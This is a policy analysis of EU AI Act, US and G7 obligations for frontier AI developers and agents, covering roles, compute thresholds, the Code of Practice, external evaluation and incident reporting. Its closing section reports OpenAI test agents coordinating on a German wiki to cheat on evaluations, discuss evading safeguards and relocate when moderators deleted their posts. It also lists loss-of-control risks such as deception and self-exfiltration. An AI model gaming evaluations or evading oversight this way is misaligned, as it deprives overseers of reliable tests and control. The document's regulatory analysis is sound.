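# What EU, US Federal and G7 Rules Require of Frontier AI Developers and AI Agents

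## Models, systems, agents and the kinds of rule that apply to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. The European Union has passed a binding law on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The United States Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government relies on its agencies' existing powers, executive orders and agreements with the companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct.

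These instruments affect whether outsiders can check a model, whom a company must tell when something goes wrong, and who pays for the harm. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, complicate all three questions. Lawmakers drafted the AI Act before agents came into wide use, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Its design tacitly assumes products with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a neat division of roles between companies.

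### Model, system, agent

The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish models from systems. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) "displays significant generality", can perform many distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, that is, first makes them available in the EU. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts began to question how far the EU's powers extend after models under test broke into outside companies' computers in 2026.

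An AI system is what a customer can use, consisting of the model, an interface, instructions and any tools the model can call. The broad legal definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

The EU AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent must be able to take in information from its surroundings and act in ways that may change them, for instance by calling other software. The Commission considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient to cover agents, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". When one company builds an agent on another company's model, the model and the system around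 it are therefore each subject to their own rules, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

### Who is responsible for what

Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails. A supermarket chain subscribes to the agent. An applicant sends the chain a link to an online folder that holds her certificates and fifteen years of family photographs. The agent classifies the photographs as irrelevant and deletes them.

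Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. The supermarket chain is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The applicant has no contract with the laboratory or the software firm.

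Rules on models apply to the developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation and give information to the firms that build on its model. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk from the most capable models, and presumes that a model carries it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

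Rules on systems apply to both the software firm and the supermarket, and how demanding they are depends on what the system is for. Sorting job applications is a "high-risk" use, the Act's category for uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The software firm must therefore manage risks, document the agent, make human oversight possible and assess the agent before selling it. The supermarket must follow the instructions for use, monitor the agent and assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. They usually would not apply to an agent that answers customers' questions or writes code. For such agents, Nannini and colleagues list few duties under the AI Act beyond transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

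Rules on harm come from other laws, mainly national negligence law and the EU's Product Liability Directive. They apply once the photographs are gone, and they determine whether the applicant can get compensation for her loss, and from whom.

Supervision is also split between the AI Office, a body inside the Commission that supervises the laboratory as provider of the model, and a national market surveillance authority, which supervises the software firm and the supermarket. The AI Office would generally supervise both model and agent if the laboratory, or another company in its corporate group, had built the agent. This rule comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and law enforcement authorities that provide their own systems. In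 either case, the national authority still supervises an outside employer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket had bought a general office agent and turned it into a recruiter, the supermarket would be the provider of the recruiter. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and such a term looks easy to add to a contract. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law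 firm CMS, a firm that modifies the model itself rather than the system around it can become a model provider, but its duties are limited to the modification.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how several jurisdictions treat agents, argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down. In its example, a deployer takes a freely downloadable model, adds software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. This seems overstated, because a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use, fits the EU AI Act's definition of a provider. The company in the example would therefore be both provider and deployer. The critique is stronger on liability, because the Act gives no method for dividing a loss between the maker of the model and the company that connected it to the database.

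### Why agents strain these rules

Nannini and colleagues distinguish agents by their ability to break a goal into steps, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, change things beyond themselves, and adjust their plans according to the results. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person can still decide whether to follow it, but in the case of the recruitment agent, the photographs were gone before anyone at the supermarket looked.

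Much of the danger in that case came from the agent's permissions, because it had a tool for deleting files and the applicant's link let visitors use it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on where it operates, which tools it can reach and what people allow it to do, while the Act's heaviest duties depend on a system's intended purpose or on a model's capability, roughly measured by computing power. Giving an existing agent a new tool can therefore raise the risk without adding any new duty.

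An agent's behaviour in one setting is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially. The same system was then installed at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is a single anecdote about 2025 models and trivial sums, but it shows why a test before release can miss how a system behaves with other users in a different setting.

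Long chains of action also make it harder for agents to comply with the Act. A provider must repeat its assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but an agent that learns from feedback or stores memories may change without anyone deliberately modifying it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No authority has had to rule on this, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Human oversight is also difficult because an employer who approved every step would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save.

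Agents rarely have a single builder or operator, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes, and the law firm Steptoe warns clients that responsibility may be hard to allocate among model developers, system providers, deployers and users. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The laboratory cannot foresee every tool that a customer will attach to its model. The supermarket using the agent knows its own use but knows little about the model, and the software firm between them depends on what the other two disclose.

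### Tests, evaluations, audits and conformity assessments

"Testing" can cover several different activities. In an internal test, the laboratory's own staff examine the model. They know it best and have the fullest access. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, argues that internal tests fall short because a company has a limited view of the risks it creates for others, and because commercial deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

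In an external evaluation, people independent of the developer run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers can still influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what becomes public, at least where the assessors need confidential information.

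An auditor examines a developer's records, technologies and practices, and reports whether the developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own stated commitments. An evaluator might find that a model can write working attack code, while an auditor might find that the company had promised to restrict such a model and did not. Without a standard or a specific promise, an auditor has little to check against, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the standards for work between AI companies and outside assessors as being at an early stage.

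Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete it before placing the system on the market. Depending on the type of system, the provider may do the assessment alone or may need an independent body. The recruitment agent would need an assessment because it is a high-risk system, but the frontier model it runs on would not.

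### Reports to regulators, to the public and to victims

A report to a regulator lets it investigate and, if necessary, intervene. The AI Act requires one after a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This duty begins in December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its guidance. Models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template.

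Public reports inform customers, researchers and journalists. Providers of high-risk systems must register them in a public EU database, and model providers must publish a summary of their training content. Neither the database nor the summary is a record of incidents, so a regulator may learn of a failure that the public never hears about.

People who are harmed have narrower rights to information. If a high-risk system helps to make a decision about a person, the deployer must tell that person that the system was used, and in some cases the person can demand an explanation. Our applicant could therefore learn that software had ranked her. These provisions would not require anyone to tell her that the software had also deleted her photographs, although data protection law sometimes requires companies to warn people about lost personal data.

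### Negligence, strict liability and fines

To win a negligence case, a victim must generally show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused her loss. It is unclear what counts as reasonable care with frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies adopting the technology could later be found negligent for decisions they made under uncertainty, and suggests that a credible audit could serve as evidence that they had been careful.

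Under strict liability, a maker must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, can be a product for this purpose. This could help the applicant a good deal, since she has no way of knowing how the software firm tested its agent.

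A regulator can fine a company for breaking the rules whether or not anyone was harmed, and the money does not go to any victim. Under the AI Act, fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of GPAI models. For large companies, the higher figure applies. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act gives citizens no right to sue under it, so they must rely on other laws. The applicant could therefore receive nothing even if the software firm were heavily fined, or win compensation under another law even if the firm had fully complied with the Act.

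### Which instruments bind, and how tightly

EU and US law are separate systems, and neither outranks the other. The instruments below are ordered from those that bind companies directly to those that bind nobody.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, such as the AI Act | Companies, directly, in every member state | Authorities can impose fines and order a product off the market |
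| EU directive, such as the Product Liability Directive | Member states, which must write it into national law that companies then follow | Victims or authorities use the national law; the Commission can sue a state that fails to act |
| US statute | Whoever the statute names | Penalties, prosecution or private lawsuits, depending on its text |
| US agency rule | Companies within the powers that Congress gave the agency | Penalties under the parent statute, though a court can strike down a rule that exceeds those powers |
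| US executive order | Federal agencies and officials; companies mostly indirectly, for example through government contracts | Usually no penalty for a company; a later president can revoke the order |
| Signed commitment | The company that signed, on the terms that it accepted | A lawsuit if the document is a contract; otherwise mainly lost trust, or a regulator's claim that the company deceived its customers |
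| G7 code of conduct | Nobody, as a matter of law | Criticism from governments and the public |

Official guidance is hard to place in this order. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies will probably follow the guidelines anyway, because the authorities that enforce the Act will also read them.

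The EU's Code of Practice for GPAI models is voluntary, but it is more closely tied to the law than a G7 code is. A provider that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Other providers must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission reserves a stronger effect, the presumption of conformity, for formal European standards. Under this presumption, authorities assume at the outset that a company complies. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the Code creates this presumption.

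A company's promises can also become law. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office can make commitments binding when a company offers them to settle an investigation, if the company built both the model and the agent on top of it. A company that breaks these commitments can be fined, and can also face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply.

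## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act contain the EU's main binding rules for frontier models. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models carry systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of all kinds, and Article 55 adds four heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The requirement to hire outside testers comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, not from these articles, so its effect depends on which companies have signed the Code and what the Code lets them skip.

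### Which models carry systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a model at the frontier today may no longer belong in the category in two years, even if it has not changed.

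Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in, with its threshold of 10^25 operations. Each of these is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Developers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

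Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would take 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The smaller model could still exceed it later, because Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Another 4 × 10^24 operations spent on these would bring its total to 1.03 × 10^25.

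A much lower figure helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest 10^23 training operations, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech would not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

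These guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, both in the document itself and on the European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. The later dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version, because its description of the supposed April text matches the 2025 document, including the figure of 10^23. Some of the confusion may come from a separate set of questions and answers that the AI Office released in 2026, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes. The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the current ones. They are not binding, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement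 on them.

### Designation, notification and rebuttal

The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, benchmark performance and number of users. It must also consider the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

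Annex XIII also lists a model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The European Commission says in its guidance on agents that these factors can be decisive. A model trained with relatively little compute that performs unusually well as an agent could therefore end up in the same category as a much larger one. However, designation affects only the model's provider, not a firm that builds an agent on it.

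Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The second date can come well before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance. A company that has reserved enough computing power for 3.6 × 10^25 operations already knows that its model will exceed the threshold. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

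A company may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the model keeps its classification. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

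### Whether computation is a good test

The threshold's main advantage is that a regulator can learn about a model while it is still in training, before anybody knows what it can do. The amount of computation is also hard to dispute, and unlike a test score, it does not depend on whether the model performed as well as it could. The Commission's guidelines justify their own, lower threshold on similar grounds, saying that it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. But they also call training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

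The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter have criticised the threshold as too broad. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make rebuttal quick and reliable, or consider measures based on capability.

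The threshold can also miss highly capable models. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training computation. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by giving it better tools. Neither adds to the training total, which matters particularly for agents.

Missing a dangerous model below the threshold seems worse than catching an unremarkable one above it. A company with an unremarkable model can rebut the presumption, and the Code asks for less detailed work where the risk is lower. A dangerous model below the threshold escapes Article 55 until the Commission notices it, and the Commission has few staff to look for such models. The drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. Christoph (2026), in *How Much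 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, still described the unit that oversees these models as small.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, a year after the drafters' warning.

### What the Act itself requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every GPAI provider must produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative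 inside it, with a similar exception for open-source models.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or to get around its safeguards, and the provider must document the results.
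- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the development of the model, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, since a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

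Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing, so a company could satisfy the wording on evaluation with its own staff. It also does not specify how long testing should take or what result should stop a release, and it has no separate rules for agents.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In July 2025, the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three were already on the market, so the later deadline applies to them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

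### The safety framework and the model report

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns the broad duties into procedures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The two main documents in that chapter are a "framework", which describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and a "model report", which explains why a particular model is safe enough to release.

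| When | What a company that follows the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Approve the framework |
| Within five business days of approval | Give the AI Office the framework, unredacted |
| Before release | Complete a full assessment of systemic risk |
| By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report | Give the AI Office the model report |
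| At least every six months, for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Update the model report |
| At least every 12 months after release | Check whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has kept to it |

In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach it. It must then explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

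Each company chooses these limits itself, though, and the Code sets no common level of risk at which every developer must stop. Two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the Code, as long as each could justify its criteria.

Every company must consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack, or causes or worsens an accident.
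- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Loss of control is the most unusual risk on the Code's list because it does not require a malicious user. The Code says possible causes of loss of control include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

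The model report must give the reasons for accepting these risks and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include the results of the relevant tests and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples are useful because a score alone does not show whether the test was too easy or the model misunderstood it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

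The company must name the attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders and calls for isolated computing environments to stop them from copying their own parameters elsewhere. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

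The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish only summaries of both documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Still, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had released no safety framework and many of the documents accompanying new models contained no safety evaluations.

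### Agents and tools in the Code

The Safety and Security chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so it does not cover agents as such. But under its introduction, companies should also consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. The lists of possible sources of risk include several that fit agents, such as the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use a computer, as well as access to tools, weak human oversight, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems.

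Evaluators must test the model with tools and supporting software equivalent to those it is expected to have in use. If a company plans to sell its model as a coding agent, testing it only as a chatbot would not be enough. Companies that run their own model in their own products must also monitor it there after release. The Code's examples of possible safeguards include ways of identifying agents, specialised protocols for communication between them, and tools for monitoring incidents.

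The company must also update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that could do this. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. This partly answers the complaint that an agent can gain a tool and become riskier without anyone taking on a new duty.

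The Code works best when the laboratory adds the tool itself. If a customer adds it, the laboratory may never find out, and the Code expects laboratories to reproduce only the uses of similar models that they know about. The Code would also have done little for the job applicant whose photographs disappeared. Her loss was serious for her, but a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. If the laboratory had identified reckless file handling as a systemic risk, it might have had to test its model for this in general, but the recruitment agent's permissions would still have been up to the software firm.

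### Who signed, and what signing changes

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either, although the Commission warns that new signatures may take a while to appear.

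The same articles of the Act apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as Anthropic for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, but the two companies prove in different ways that they have fulfilled them. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Christoph adds that, under the guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and other companies can expect more requests for information.

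This benefit is procedural and fairly modest. A signatory that neglects its safety work can still breach the Act. Once a formal European standard exists, it will also replace the Code as the usual way to demonstrate compliance.

For external evaluation, however, the difference could be considerable, because only the Code explicitly requires it. A company that has not signed could argue that its internal tests are an adequate substitute, and the Commission would have to decide whether they are. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers have signed. The Commission prefers to settle questions in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers, so any such argument may well take place out of public view.

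### When outsiders must test a model

The Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as their own staff, test a model for each systemic risk. Signatories may skip the external testing in two situations.

The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models lets a company compare its new model with an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must not create any materially different way for harm to happen, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

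A company may also do without external evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify its use of either exception in the model report.

Both exceptions have a sensible rationale. A company that releases a smaller, weaker version of a model it has already tested would learn little by repeating every external test. And according to Christoph, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Without an exception, a shortage of evaluators could block the release of a safe model or push companies to hire unqualified people.

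The exception for weaker models does not seem especially worrying at the frontier, because a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors cannot use it. Small increases could in principle add up if each model served as the reference for the next, but the company would have to fully assess each model and submit a report. A model from before July 2025 can also serve as the reference even if no outsider has tested it. This is a weakness in the rule, but such a model is now well behind the frontier.

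The exception for failed searches is harder to defend because it depends on the company's own effort, and the company has a commercial interest in releasing the model soon. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation would take eight weeks, even if the company signed a contract with the evaluators immediately. A company that started late could find that nobody suitable was available. The requirement to search early is meant to prevent this, but the Code does not define "early". The AI Office could largely close this gap by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and refusing to accept that a search had failed while anyone on the list was free.

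### Whether this amounts to an audit

The company chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office. The Code does not specify who pays the evaluator, but it requires the company to provide enough computing power, engineering support and time. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A single paid contract probably would not create such dependence, but independence would be more doubtful if an evaluator earned most of its income from one company. The Code does not set a percentage of income above which an evaluator is no longer independent.

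Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to inspect the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and to test a version with the fewest safeguards, because a model with its usual safeguards may refuse to help with an attack it is able to carry out. But the company must provide only "adequate" access, and it may weigh the risk that wider access would expose the model to theft. During the drafting, industry objected that the proposed access went far beyond existing practice and wanted alternatives such as bug bounties and research after release to count instead. The final wording leaves much room for argument about what is adequate in a particular case.

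Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the model report, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. Evaluators are supposed to decide for themselves whether to publish their findings. After release, the company must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not take legal action against these evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than those for testing before release, when a warning would be most useful.

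This is a fairly serious system of external evaluation, but it is not an audit in the usual sense. The evaluators examine what the model can do. Nobody asks them to check whether the company has followed its own framework, whether its managers ignored a warning, or whether its report to the AI Office is complete. The company itself checks its conduct each year. The Code mentions outside auditors as something a company may have "if available", and it calls for independent security reviews when the company's own expertise is inadequate.

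The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company safety frameworks and found at least one that required regular independent audits of security controls. Two others did not mention any internal or external audit function, and for several companies it found no public framework. The AI Office can more easily insist on an audit if a company has promised it in its framework, because the Code commits signatories to implementing their frameworks. But the company can remove the promise in the next version, as long as it records and explains the change.

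The AI Office comes closest to being an auditor. It receives the framework, the model report and the evaluators' findings, and can compare them. It can also appoint experts to evaluate a model, in which case the company doesn't choose the evaluator. The Office has a small staff and many other tasks, so it is unlikely to do this for every release.

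## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki: what counts as a serious incident

After a model's release, the AI Office depends heavily on the company to report problems. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on an episode that probably did not meet the legal definition of a serious incident.

In May and June, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. Anyone can edit the site, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents left roughly 18,000 posts. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they swapped tips for cheating on OpenAI's evaluation tasks. They also discussed ways around the company's safeguards. When volunteer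 moderators started deleting the pages, one agent posted the name of a backup page for the others.

Outside researchers found the posts in late August and published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident on Saturday, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing such cases, according to the technology site Gizmodo. On Monday 7 September, the Commission said it had received an incident report.

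### Dates and numbers

The agents probably used the wiki for less than the two months that many accounts report. According to a timeline that the developer Simon Willison gives from the researchers' report, agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. If they stopped at the end of June, they were active there for a little over five weeks. The news site TechSpot says they were active for around six weeks.

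Counts of the posts differ too. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE gives about 17,000 posts, and *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, gives about 18,000 messages.

The legally important date is when OpenAI learned what its agents had done, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that none of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer the allegation about executives.

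### The four outcomes in the definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to at least one of four outcomes. The malfunction is easy to establish here, because OpenAI itself calls the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. Showing that the malfunction led to one of the four outcomes is harder.

*Death or serious harm to health.* Nobody has reported either.

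The incident was not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, because a hobby wiki is not critical infrastructure. The disruption was also reversible, since moderators could delete the posts and the researchers could still rebuild the deleted pages from the edit history.

*Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.* This is the most open-ended of the four, because the wording does not require the breach to be serious. If the agents had posted personal data from their tasks, OpenAI might have broken data protection law. But the press accounts describe test answers and evasion tips, not personal data.

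*Serious harm to property or the environment.* The wiki's owner could argue that thousands of unwanted posts damaged the site. But the posts seem mainly to have wasted the moderators' time, which is not property. The argument would be much stronger if the agents had overwritten the wiki's own articles and nobody had kept a copy.

The words "directly or indirectly" loosen the link between the malfunction and the harm, but some harm must still occur. On the public facts, the wiki episode was therefore probably not a serious incident. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article from a training company, Hennis (2026) also doubts that the Act required the report. There is a separate dispute about whether Article 55 covers models still being tested.

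Official guidance does not settle the matter. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September, covers only high-risk systems under Article 73. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft does not address the separate duty for models.

### How quickly a company must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, come from the voluntary Code of Practice, although Nolan attributes them to Article 55. OpenAI committed itself to these deadlines by signing the Code. A company that has not signed could argue that a different period was reasonable.

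Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the Code's full text, which sets deadlines for the initial report by type of harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.
- **Ten days** for a death.
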